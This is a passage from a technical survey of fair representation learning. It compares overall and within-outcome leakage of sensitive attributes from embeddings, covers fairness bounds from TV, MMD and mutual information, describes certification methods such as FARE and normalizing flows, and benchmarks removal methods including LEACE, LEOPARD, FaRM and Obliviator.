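These results reflect the use of weak probes more than the choice between overall and conditional measurement. A neural network that ignored W found nearly all the leakage, and the overall AUC averaged only 0.003 higher than the conditional AUC. The difference grew with the association but averaged at most 0.010 even in the third of pairs with the largest |β|. For most of these pairs, an evaluator using a neural network would have reached the same conclusion without separating the outcomes.

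The linear attacks show the conflict between the linear guarantees. A linear attacker that was also given W had an average conditional AUC of 0.579 on CLIP embeddings, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

TC-LEACE helped less on CelebA than on the X-rays. Comparisons between people who differ in the hidden label accounted for a loss of 0.011 to 0.014 in a linear classifier's task AUC with LEACE, and 0.004 to 0.007 with TC-LEACE. This improvement was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses, and it came almost entirely from the strongly associated pairs of labels. For the weakly associated pairs, the loss was slightly larger with TC-LEACE than with LEACE, probably because TC-LEACE removes two directions instead of one.

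A sender can estimate this loss before choosing a method, using a formula from He and colleagues that needs only the original embeddings. The formula predicted the loss from LEACE for each CelebA pair with an average error of about 0.003.

### Kernel-based equalised odds

Equalised odds is a fairness condition that requires a model to make positive predictions equally often for each group among people with the same true outcome. If Z has no conditional leakage, every model that uses only Z satisfies this condition. In *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, Ni and Huo (2025) propose measuring violations with a single MMD, which they call EOₖ. They reweight the members of group 1 so that the group's outcome rates match those of group 0, then compute the MMD between the groups.

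In the lending example, 30 percent of the reweighted group 1 repaid and 70 percent defaulted. Of those who repaid, 62.5 percent have the value "high", and none of those who defaulted do, so 18.75 percent of the reweighted group has it, compared with 50 percent of group 0. With the matching kernel, EOₖ is √2 × 0.3125, or 0.44, while the ordinary MMD between the groups is zero.

Ni and Huo also derive a trade-off. Let D be the MMD between the members of group 1 who repaid and those who defaulted. Then

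|β| × D ≤ overall MMD + EOₖ.

This follows from the triangle inequality, because the reweighting moves the distribution of group 1 by a distance of exactly |β| × D. In the example, D is 0.88 and |β| × D is 0.44, so an embedding that distinguishes the outcomes this well in group 1 and has an overall MMD of zero must have an EOₖ of at least 0.44. The bound shows how much conditional leakage a sender must accept to remove overall leakage.

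But a low EOₖ does not establish equalised odds. The reweighting mixes the outcomes before comparing the groups, so opposite differences can cancel. In the coin-toss example, half of each group has Z = 1 after reweighting, so EOₖ is zero even though Z and W together reveal everyone's group. Ni and Huo state that minimising EOₖ enforces equalised odds when W and S are independent, but for this case they prove only that EOₖ limits differences between the groups' overall rates of positive predictions. Differences cannot cancel in this way in the sum of separate MMDs that Veitch and colleagues use. Ni and Huo's work is theoretical, so it gives no evidence of how often cancellation happens with real embeddings.

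### Choosing between overall and within-outcome leakage

Within-outcome leakage is the natural target if the sender has authorised one task and outcome rates really differ between groups. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two targets on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, using the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues. For the tests below, they widened the difference in outcome rates by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer.

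On Dutch census data, aligning the groups overall lowered the best probe's overall AUC from 0.77 to 0.52, but its within-outcome AUC rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. The task AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Aligning the groups within outcomes instead lowered the best probe's within-outcome AUC to 0.56 and its overall AUC to 0.68, and the task AUC was 0.89.

Conditional leakage also does not change when outcome rates change, as long as the mix of people with each outcome in each group stays the same. Parikh and colleagues prove this and confirm it in their experiments. Overall independence from S can be lost under the same change. If repayment in group 1 fell from 80 to 40 percent in the lending example, only 25 percent of that group would have the value "high", compared with 50 percent of group 0, and the embedding would no longer be independent of S.

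Contrary to their view, privacy is a reason to prefer the overall target to the within-outcome one, because a measure of conditional leakage excludes whatever W reveals, however harmful that is. Stadler and colleagues show that a service which predicts whether a face is "attractive" also reveals something about gender, which users may not expect. If S is an illness and W is whether someone takes a drug for it, an embedding with no conditional leakage could disclose almost every diagnosis, and only the overall measure would show this. Treating W as permitted information is also questionable if the recorded outcomes are biased, such as past decisions that discriminated against one group.

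Removing conditional leakage can also hide medically important differences. If patients with a disease are usually sicker in one group, aligning the groups forces the encoder to give patients of different severity the same embedding. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

Veitch and colleagues choose between the targets based on what causes what. They want predictions that would stay the same if S changed while everything unaffected by S stayed fixed. If the outcome causes the data, as a disease causes the signs in an X-ray, such predictions are independent of S among people with the same outcome. If the data cause the outcome, and W and S are associated only because some third factor affects both, the predictions are independent of S overall. An evaluator can rarely verify such assumptions for records as complicated as loan applications, but they show why one target cannot suit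 every dataset.

Conditional leakage can be measured only on people with labels for both the task and the sensitive attribute. Deka and Sutherland point out that the overall version of their method works even if one group has only task labels and another has only sensitive-attribute labels. A sender who doesn't know what recipients will predict also has no W to condition on, and an embedding with no conditional leakage for loan repayment may have a great deal for another outcome.

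## What a leakage reading implies about unfair decisions

A successful probe shows that a recipient could use an embedding to treat two groups differently, but not that any recipient will. Recipients' decisions may still be unfair if the probe fails. A sender has to say what fairness requires before connecting leakage with decisions.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if it makes positive decisions, such as approving a loan, equally often in both groups. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would default. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* adds the differences for these two outcomes to get a single equalised-odds gap. Equal opportunity requires equal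 rates for only one of the outcomes.

Parity and equalised odds can conflict. In the lending example where 80 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0 repay, a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equalised odds but have a parity gap of 50 points. If the bank instead approves everyone with the value "high" in that example's two-value embedding, it approves half of each group, so the parity gap is zero. But it approves all of group 0's repayers and only 62.5 percent of group 1's. It also approves 28.6 percent of group 0's defaulters and none of group 1's, so the equalised-odds gap is 0.375 + 0.286, or 0.66.

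### From low leakage to equal approval rates

The argument that low leakage makes decisions fair runs as follows:

1. The recipient's decisions depend only on the embedding.
2. Any yes-or-no rule therefore approves the people whose embeddings lie in some region A, and its parity gap is the absolute difference between P₀(A) and P₁(A).
3. TV is the largest such difference over all regions, so no rule can have a parity gap above TV.
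4. TV between the groups is small.
5. Every recipient's parity gap is therefore small.

The first premise fails if a bank combines the embedding with other data. The second and third are mathematical facts, and the limit they give cannot be tightened. In the three-value example, where TV is 0.2, a bank that approves only people with the value a accepts 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1, so the gap of 20 percentage points equals the limit.

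*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* proves the limit by using the recipient's classifier as a probe. If a bank approves group 0 more often, someone can guess "group 0" for every approved applicant and "group 1" for everyone else. The balanced accuracy of these guesses is 50 percent plus half the parity gap, and the best possible probe does at least as well. If the bank's parity gap is 30 points, the best probe on its embeddings therefore has a balanced accuracy of at least 65 percent. The limit holds whether the recipient cares only about profit or wants to discriminate.

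For equalised odds, the corresponding limit is the sum of the TVs between the groups, calculated separately for each outcome, so conditional leakage matters. Low overall leakage gives no protection by itself. In the coin-toss example, Z is independent of S, but among people with the same outcome, a rule that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves all of one group and none of the other. *Fair Representation* (2021) proves that low overall leakage gives some protection if the embedding also predicts the outcome well. If Z is independent of S and determines the outcome exactly, the groups have the same distribution of Z within each outcome. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal outcome rates, but the paper also derives limits for embeddings that come close to meeting them.

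### Why a failed probe is not enough

The fourth premise requires an upper bound on TV, but a probe gives only a lower bound. If the best of several probes has a balanced accuracy of 52 percent, the largest possible parity gap could be anywhere from 4 to 100 percentage points.

Balunović and colleagues show that the parity gap suggested by a probe's accuracy can be much smaller than the gap a recipient could produce. They repeated Gupta and colleagues' attack on Adult embeddings trained to make an adversary as uncertain as possible. Classifiers of the kind used in training were right 50.0 percent of the time, which would suggest a parity gap of zero for every recipient. After a simple preprocessing step, another classifier was right 85.2 percent of the time. If that is balanced accuracy, a recipient could build a decision rule with a parity gap of 70 points. For LAFTR, the adversarial method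 from the 2018 paper on transferable representations, a larger network raised accuracy from 72.1 to 84.6 percent.

### Limits from mutual information

Gupta and colleagues prove that mutual information also limits the parity gap. Processing an embedding cannot add information about S, so the decisions contain at most I(Z;S) bits about it. Decisions with a parity gap of Δ must also contain at least a certain number of bits about S, and this minimum grows with Δ. Earlier papers had relied only on the fact that processing cannot add information, which does not by itself limit the gap in approval rates.

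For two groups of equal size, the minimum is

I(Z;S) ≥ 1 − H((1 + Δ)/2),

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The three-value embedding has 0.043 bits of mutual information, so the parity gap cannot exceed 0.24. The true maximum is 0.2. The limit falls slowly, though. An embedding with a hundredth of a bit could still allow a gap of almost 12 points.

A sender must therefore find an upper bound on the mutual information. Gupta and colleagues start from the identity

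I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S),

where X is the original data. The first term is everything the embedding retains about the data, and the second is what it retains about differences between people in the same group. Overestimating the first and underestimating the second gives an upper bound on I(Z;S). In their experiments, however, they usually subtracted the second term twice because this gave better results, and the quantity they minimised was then no longer an upper bound. This was FCRL, one of the two methods whose embeddings let Deka and Sutherland's probes reach 100 percent accuracy.

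### What a small MMD rules out

MMD limits the gap between the two groups' average scores if the recipient's score is a smooth function built from the kernel's bumps. If the score is a constant plus a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ and centres cᵢ, the gap is at most L × MMD, where L² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all i and j.

For the two overlapping normal distributions with means 0 and 1, MMD at bandwidth 1 is 0.42. Suppose a bank scores each applicant as 0.5 plus 0.4 times their similarity to the point −1. L is then 0.4, so the groups' average scores can differ by at most 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.17, and they actually differ by 0.12. But if the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.63, it approves 69 percent of group 0 and 31 percent of group 1, a parity gap of 38 percentage points.

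The limit doesn't apply to the approvals because a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1, while every function in the Gaussian kernel's class is continuous. For the striped groups with ω = 10, MMD at bandwidth 1 is practically zero, yet a rule that follows the stripes has a parity gap of 64 points. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression is not exactly in the class either. Sums of bumps can approximate it, but the approximation may need a large L, which weakens the limit.

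### Distances built for particular decision rules

Researchers have designed distances around the rules recipients might use, so those rules don't have to suit a kernel. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (2022) introduced sIPM, whose sigmoid functions are the scores that logistic regression computes. sIPM is therefore the largest gap between groups' average scores that any logistic regression could produce, whatever outcome it predicts. It also limits the gap from yes-or-no rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, because a sigmoid with very large weights is almost a step function.

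The protection is much weaker for other rules. For the striped groups with ω = 10, sIPM is 0.08, so no linear rule can have a parity gap above 8 points, but the rule that follows the stripes has a gap of 64 points. The paper also proves limits for a larger class of predictors, but the predictors in it must be very smooth.

The ReLU-based distance of Park and colleagues covers less smooth predictors, but their theorem applies only to fairness measures that change gradually with the score, such as the difference in average scores. It does not apply to the ordinary parity gap, which counts how many people score above one half, so it does not cover a bank's decisions to approve or reject applicants.

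They trained encoders on the Adult data, Dutch census data and a crime dataset, then trained three kinds of predictor on the embeddings. The trade-off between accuracy and the gap in average scores was about as good as with competing methods, and slightly better on the crime data. Computing the distance requires searching for the best weights from several random starting points. The search can stop short of the maximum, so the reported distance, like a probe's accuracy, may be too low.

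*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead penalises distance covariance, another measure of dependence, and derives fairness bounds for new predictors that replace the original one. If the weight on removing sensitive information is fixed, the measured dependence gets close to its level at the best trade-off between task performance and fairness as the amount of data grows. That level may be above zero.

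### Leaky embeddings and fair decisions

TV sets an upper limit on how unfair a recipient can be, but the actual unfairness may be much lower. In the hidden-digit example, TV is 1, but a bank that used logistic regression would have a parity gap close to zero. Cerrato and colleagues also found leaky embeddings that still led to fair allocations.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether less leakage goes with fairer predictions. In one task, a classifier labelled tweets as happy or sad, and the sensitive attribute was dialect (African American or Standard American English). In the other, a classifier predicted which of 28 professions a person in the Bias in Bios dataset has, and the sensitive attribute was gender. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a neural-network probe. To measure fairness, they calculated the share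 of each class that the classifier labelled correctly in each group, combined the differences between groups across classes, and subtracted the result from 100 percent.

The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Method | Tweets, leakage | Tweets, fairness | Biographies, leakage | Biographies, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| Repeated linear removal | 86.7 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 88.6 |
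| Three training adversaries | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| Resampling the training data | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Giving the classifier S | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Mixing the groups' embeddings | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |

Across the eight methods in the study, the correlation between low leakage and fairness was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. The method that gives S to the classifier leaks S completely, yet it was among the fairest on both tasks. The method that mixes the groups' embeddings leaked least but did not improve fairness on the biographies.

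The correlations are weak evidence. Shen and colleagues calculated them from 20,000 random draws for each of five families of methods, using distributions fitted to the five runs of each method. Taking more draws does not increase the number of methods compared. They also compared overall leakage with a form of equal opportunity, which depends on leakage among people with the same outcome, so the two need not be closely related.

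The individual rows are more convincing. In the training tweets, 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 percent of the sad ones in Standard American English, so a classifier could do well by relying on dialect. Resampling can remove that advantage without removing dialect information from the embedding. With resampling, fairness on tweets rose from 61 to 91 percent, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

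Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make a similar point about stereotypes in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. How strongly a language model associates a group with certain words can be independent of whether its predictions are fair.

### Fair because inaccurate

A classifier that approves everyone has no parity gap and satisfies equalised odds. Less extreme failures also look fair by these measures. Suppose a bank approves 90 percent of the people in group 1 who would repay and 70 percent of those in group 0. If it then replaces a random half of its decisions with coin tosses, the rates become 70 and 60 percent. The gap has halved, but people who would repay are worse off in both groups, which critics call levelling down.

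A removal method can have the same effect by destroying information about the task, so a fairness figure means little without the same classifier's accuracy. Levelling down does not explain the tweet results in Shen and colleagues' study, where every method produced a more accurate classifier than ordinary training did.

Losing accuracy by removing sensitive information is a serious concern in medicine. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves that removal cannot be effective without reducing performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary training encodes sensitive information only if it helps predict the outcome, so removing it also removes information useful for prediction. Removal can improve accuracy only if the association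 it removes is absent where the model will be used.

They tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, covering 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When test data matched training data, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where S was hardest to predict from the images.

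Jones and colleagues then biased the training data against one group and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped that group only when they had corrupted its images and S was easy to predict. It helped little when they had dropped some of the group's cases or changed its labels. The study measured accuracy in each group rather than parity gaps, so a sender who wants equal approval rates might still accept the loss.

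### Certificates from normalizing flows

A certificate is an upper limit on the parity gap of every classifier that a recipient could train on the embeddings. Balunović and colleagues obtain a certificate by using a separate normalizing flow for each group. Because the flows give the probability of an embedding in each group, the best possible classifier of S can pick the group in which the embedding is more probable, without any training. The sender applies this rule to a sample from each group and estimates TV as the difference between the shares of the two samples assigned to group 1. With about 3,500 people per group, the true TV exceeds the estimate by more than 0.05 at most 5 percent of the time.

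This margin covers only sampling error, not errors in the estimated distributions of the original data. If each estimated distribution is within 0.05 of the true one in TV, the certificate rises by 0.1. But checking that distance involves the same problem that makes TV hard to measure. Balunović and colleagues tested the certificates with trained classifiers, which did not refute them, but this doesn't prove that the certificates hold.

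On the Adult data, the calculated upper limit on any classifier's accuracy in predicting S was 61.1 percent, and the strongest attack reached 59.6 percent. Task accuracy was 84.4 percent, compared with about 86 percent for the adversarial methods. On Heritage Health, the parity gap of one classifier fell from 0.39 to 0.08, while its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The loss of accuracy was much larger on a crime dataset, where the outcome and the sensitive attribute are closely related. Lowering TV from 1.00 to 0.53 reduced accuracy from 85 to 83 percent, but lowering it to 0.23 reduced accuracy to 69 percent.

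Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, point out that the sender must know S for every new person to choose the right flow. The flows must also keep as many coordinates as the original data, which takes a lot of computation for images. Their own encoder does not need S after training. It brings each group's embeddings close to a standard normal distribution by comparing the frequency components (characteristic functions) of the two distributions. If the weights on the frequencies follow a normal distribution, this distance is equivalent to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, so a small value does not limit every recipient's parity gap. A simplified version of the method offers guarantees for common classifiers such as logistic regression.

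### Certificates from a finite set of embeddings

*FARE* avoids estimating the distribution of the original data by allowing only a few distinct embeddings. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells through a series of questions about their data and gives everyone in a cell the same embedding. The questions are chosen during training to separate the outcomes while keeping the groups mixed.

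The sender then calculates the certificate from data in three separate parts:

1. The training data give a confidence interval for the size of each group in the population.
2. A second sample gives an upper confidence limit, for each cell, on how well anyone could guess S there.
3. A third sample shows how common the cells are. The sender averages the limits over these people and adds a margin for sampling error.
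4. The result is an upper limit on balanced accuracy. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the limit on the parity gap.

The chances of error in all the steps add up to at most 5 percent. If the three-value embedding came from such a tree and the sender knew the groups were equally large, the certificate would be about 0.30 with 2,000 people in each of the last two samples. With 20,000 in each, it would be about 0.23, close to the true TV of 0.2.

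On Heritage Health, a classifier trained on one tree's embeddings had 79.3 percent accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. None of 24 more classifiers trained on the same embeddings exceeded that bound, even though half were trained to be as unfair as possible. Some of those trained only for accuracy were less fair than the original classifier, so testing only one kind of model would have understated the risk.

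The tree cannot preserve differences between people in the same cell. Even when fairness was ignored, its best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a classifier using the original data. The loss can be larger when recipients predict something new. With the measured parity gap held to 20 points, accuracy in predicting one group of medical conditions was 69.8 percent with *FARE* and 75.0 percent with normalizing flows. Certificates can also be far above the measured gap. Across five such prediction tasks, embeddings that met the 20-point limit in tests had certificates between 48 and 73 points. All the main experiments used tabular data, for which decision trees work well, so they do not show that the approach would suit photographs or scans.

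A more recent method lets the sender choose the limit on the parity gap and the probability that the limit holds. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, base the guarantee on an optimised adversary and report that the guarantee held for a range of recipients' models on three datasets. The limit covers every recipient only if the adversary is close to the best possible one, which a decision tree's certificate does not require.

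No certificate holds for every population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no embedding designed in advance can guarantee demographic parity for all distributions of people. If an encoder distinguishes anyone, it must give different embeddings to some pair of people from different groups. In a population made up only of people like those two, a classifier could approve everyone in one group and no one in the other. A lender that certifies its embeddings on applicants in one state would therefore need a new sample and a new certificate before relying on them in another state.

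## Comparing removal methods by their leakage readings

A sender choosing between two removal methods will rarely have a certificate for either. Usually the sender has only the papers that introduced them, each reporting that its method leaves less information about S than earlier ones did. The sender can rank the methods by these readings only if the evaluators measured both in the same way and the embeddings are about equally useful.

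### Matching the conditions for MMD

An evaluator can hold constant most of what affects MMD: the kernel, the rule for choosing the bandwidth, the estimator and the number of people in each group. The evaluator should apply the bandwidth rule separately to each method's embeddings, so that no method can lower its MMD just by shrinking them.

Differences in the number of coordinates are harder to correct for. Suppose method A produces 768 coordinates and method B produces 50, all independent with variance 1. The groups differ only in the mean of one coordinate, by 2 for A and by 1 for B. The best possible classifier predicts the group correctly for 84.1 percent of people with A and 69.1 percent with B. But at the median bandwidth, squared MMD is 0.0016 for A and 0.0060 for B, so A looks better even though it leaks more. Dividing each value by how much it varies when the labels are shuffled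 doesn't fix this, because A and B then look about equally leaky. MMD alone is therefore a poor way to rank methods that produce embeddings of different lengths.

### Matching the conditions for probes

Probe accuracies can be compared without matching units, but they depend on how hard the evaluator tries to predict the sensitive attribute. Akbari and colleagues attacked every method in their comparison with the same ten classifiers and reported the highest accuracy for each. Three of the classifiers were neural networks with two hidden layers, trained from different random starting points, and seven were support vector classifiers with different settings.

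They also describe a case where neural networks alone would have been misleading. On embeddings from a single encoder with four hidden layers, the networks scored at chance, while a support vector classifier reached about 80 percent. After the researchers compressed the embeddings into fewer coordinates, the networks did about as well as the support vector classifier. The original embeddings had contained the information, but the networks had not learned to use it.

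Saillenfest and Lemberger used a weaker attack, averaging five runs of a standard scikit-learn neural network. Among the methods they tested on the Bias in Bios biographies was KRaM, an earlier kernel-based method, after which the attack predicted gender with an average accuracy of 56.4 percent, 2.9 points above the majority rate. When Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and four other earlier methods on the same kind of embeddings, accuracy stayed at least about 8 points above the majority rate for every method. Differences in how the two groups implemented the methods may explain part of this gap, but comparing one figure from each paper would compare the attackers as much as the removal methods.

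Datasets with the same name can have different chance levels. Both papers use DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled by dialect as a stand-in for race. Saillenfest and Lemberger's version has equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, while in Akbari and colleagues' sentiment version 63 percent of the tweets are in Standard American English. A probe that predicts dialect with 62 percent accuracy shows clear leakage on the first version, but on the second it is less accurate than always guessing Standard American English.

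Attackers should also have the same knowledge of each method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) altered a language model's internal states to make its text less toxic, then trained probes to recover the original toxicity label from the altered states. Probe accuracy was 71.3 percent after a published method that matches the two groups' means and covariances, and 77.1 percent after their own method. But anyone who knows the published method's formula can reverse it, which raised probe accuracy to 84.9 percent. Their own method has no inverse, so its result stayed at 77.1 percent, now the lower of the two.

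### Trade-off curves

An encoder that gives everyone the same embedding is useless but would rank first on leakage alone, so a fair comparison has to match utility too. Most removal methods have a setting that controls their strength, and an evaluator can measure leakage and utility at several values of that setting. Plotting utility against leakage gives a trade-off curve for each method. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, it keeps more utility at every level of leakage. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much leakage the sender can accept.

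Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions, choosing the projection that makes the MMD between groups small. The number of dimensions kept is called the rank, and a lower rank removes more information of every kind. The table gives some of their results on Bias in Bios for the "cascaded" version of LEOPARD. FaRM is an earlier method that uses a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group. Accuracies are in percent. The last column is a second measure of leakage, which is explained below along with the step that the cascaded version adds.

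| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Description length, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD, rank 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 190.8 |
| LEOPARD, rank 200 | 57.3 | 68.1 | 191.2 |
| LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 192.2 |
| LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 193.5 |

Comparing FaRM and LEOPARD at equal leakage is more informative than comparing FaRM with LEOPARD at rank 50, which requires weighing 4.7 points of gender accuracy against 1.5 points of profession accuracy. LEOPARD at a rank between 200 and 250 would match FaRM's gender accuracy of 58.8 percent and keep a profession accuracy of about 69 percent, 14 points higher than FaRM's.

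A sender who doesn't know the recipient's task needs a more general measure of utility. For word embeddings, Saillenfest and Lemberger found the half of the dataset closest to each word before removal and again after it, then averaged the overlap between the two halves over all words. Random embeddings would score 0.50. LEOPARD at rank 125 scored 0.76 and FaRM scored 0.67, and gender could be predicted with similar accuracy after either method.

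Curves are comparable only if the methods start from the same embeddings and data. Akbari and colleagues applied their method, Obliviator, to tweets until a probe's accuracy for race was 55 percent. A classifier could still predict sentiment with 74.5 percent accuracy when both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, but its accuracy was 57.8 percent when 80 percent of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80 percent of the sad ones in the other. Obliviator also reduced accuracy at predicting profession much less on embeddings from DeepSeek, a large language model, than on those from the older and smaller BERT.

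A method's curve can also depend on which training runs are chosen. Akbari and colleagues reported the lowest curve from several runs, while Simai and colleagues reported the best of five runs for every method they compared. The lowest curve is a better guide for a sender who will train a method only once.

### Grading a method by its own training measure

LEOPARD's training lowers MMD, so ranking methods by MMD would favor it over methods trained in other ways, even if those methods removed more information. Saillenfest and Lemberger avoided this by evaluating LEOPARD with probe accuracy and description length. LEOPARD beats FaRM on one of these measures but not on the other.

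### Accuracy and description length

LEOPARD at rank 50 hides gender better than FaRM when measured by probe accuracy (54.1 against 58.8 percent). FaRM does better when measured by description length (236.9 kilobits against LEOPARD's 193.5), for which higher values are supposed to mean less leakage.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define this measure with a story about two people. Alice knows everyone's embedding and group, Bob knows only the embeddings, and Alice wants to tell Bob the groups in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the true group. They start without a trained probe, so they build one along the way:

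1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block of people without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per person for K groups.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on these labels.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the labels of the next block.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue until Bob has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and each new block roughly doubled the total amount of data included.

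Suppose 100,000 people are split into two equal groups, so that sending every label without a probe would take 100 kilobits. With either of two embeddings, a well-trained probe predicts the group with 89 percent accuracy and accurate probabilities, and each label then takes 0.5 bits to send. With the first embedding, the probe reaches this level after 1,600 labels, so the description length is 1,600 + 0.5 × 98,400 bits, or about 51 kilobits. With the second, the probe learns nothing until it has 50,000 labels and then reaches the same level, so the description length is 75 kilobits.

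A removal method improves its accuracy reading by limiting what a fully trained probe can do, but it can also improve its description length by slowing the probe's learning. Voita and Titov wanted a measure that accounts for the effort of learning. In one of their tests, a probe predicted random labels for words more accurately than parts of speech (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the parts of speech. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) later used description length to evaluate a removal method.

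Slower learning gives a sender some protection, because few recipients have 100,000 labelled people. But it doesn't explain FaRM's advantage here. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated description length on 100,000 biographies with two gender labels. Alice could send those labels in 100 kilobits without using the embeddings, and both methods' readings are far above that. A probe exceeds this baseline only by making confident mistakes, so a larger excess indicates a worse probe rather than less information about gender.

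The software may also have counted most labels twice. LEOPARD's readings level off at about 193 kilobits on the biographies and 34 on the word embeddings, close to double the baselines of 100 and 17 kilobits. FaRM's reading would still be above the baseline if halved, at 118 kilobits. The disagreement is therefore no reason to prefer FaRM, and a probe predicted gender from FaRM's embeddings with 58.8 percent accuracy. Probe accuracy was lower for LEOPARD, but this doesn't prove that LEOPARD leaks less, since a stronger probe might do better on either method's embeddings.

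### Why LEOPARD equalises the means first

The cascaded version of LEOPARD begins with a form of LEACE, which removes the one direction in which the two groups' means differ. It then searches the remaining 767 dimensions for a projection with a low MMD. Neither step is enough by itself, since gender could still be predicted with 98.6 percent accuracy after LEACE alone and 82.1 percent after LEOPARD alone at rank 150. Combining them at the same rank reduced the accuracy to 55.9 percent.

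In theory, the MMD step should make the first step unnecessary, because an MMD of zero with a Gaussian kernel implies equal means. But training ends with an MMD above zero, and Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that the objective doesn't specifically require equal means.

A difference in group means can survive training on MMD even when a linear classifier can detect it easily. Suppose an embedding has 767 coordinates of noise with variance 1, plus one coordinate where the group means are 0.3 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is right for 93 percent of people. Yet with a single Gaussian kernel and Saillenfest and Lemberger's bandwidth rule, squared MMD is only about 0.00004. It is this small because the difference of 0.3 is tiny relative to the typical distance between two people's embeddings, about 39. The classifier still works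 well because 0.3 is three times the standard deviation of the last coordinate. Removing the difference would therefore barely improve the MMD training objective, whereas LEACE sets any difference in means to zero, however small.

Adding the LEACE step to FaRM and KRaM changed gender accuracy by less than a point. Those two methods had already removed the differences that a linear classifier can use.

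### Which gaps are larger than chance

If a probe has accuracy p on n unrelated people, the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). For an accuracy of 55 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 test people and 0.3 points with 100,000. For the difference in accuracy between two methods tested on separate groups of these sizes, the margins are about 4.4 and 0.4 points. Testing both methods on the same people usually makes the margins smaller.

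Saillenfest and Lemberger's test set had almost exactly 100,000 biographies. The table shows which of their gaps in gender accuracy exceed these margins, and which would have done so with only 1,000.

| Comparison | Gap, points | Exceeds margin with 1,000? | Exceeds margin with 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM and LEOPARD at rank 50 | 4.7 | barely | yes |
| LEOPARD at ranks 150 and 50 | 1.8 | no | yes |
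| LEOPARD at rank 50 and the majority rate | 0.6 | no | yes |
| KRaM and LEOPARD at rank 150 | 0.5 | no | barely |

These margins account only for which people were in the test set. Retraining the method or the probe also changes the result, and once that variation is included, the half-point gap between KRaM and LEOPARD is too small to rely on. Differences in implementation can matter even more. Saillenfest and Lemberger cite a published gender accuracy of 55.6 percent for FaRM, but their own implementation gave 58.8. This 3.2-point difference is ten times the margin of error for a single accuracy on their test set, and testing on more people would not reduce it.

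### Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder

Obliviator trains a series of encoders to lower HSIC. After training each one, it selects new features that are related to the original embedding but uncorrelated with S, which makes it easier for the next encoder to keep useful information. An unsupervised version needs only labels for S, while a supervised version also uses task labels. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator kept more utility than every earlier method they tested, at every level of leakage.

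In October 2026, Simai and colleagues reported better results with a simpler method, a conditional autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the embedding from the code and the person's value of S. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and S. Louizos and colleagues had also given S to the decoder separately in 2015, but with an MMD penalty. The method of Simai and colleagues uses no task labels.

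Simai and colleagues justify the reconstruction term with an identity. If the code Z is a fixed function of the original embedding X and is independent of S, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S),

where H(X|S) is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows S, and H(X|Z,S) is what remains after they also see the code. The first term doesn't depend on the encoder. If the decoder can reconstruct X perfectly, the second is zero, and the code contains as much information about X as any such code can. This guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and exact independence, and real training achieves neither.

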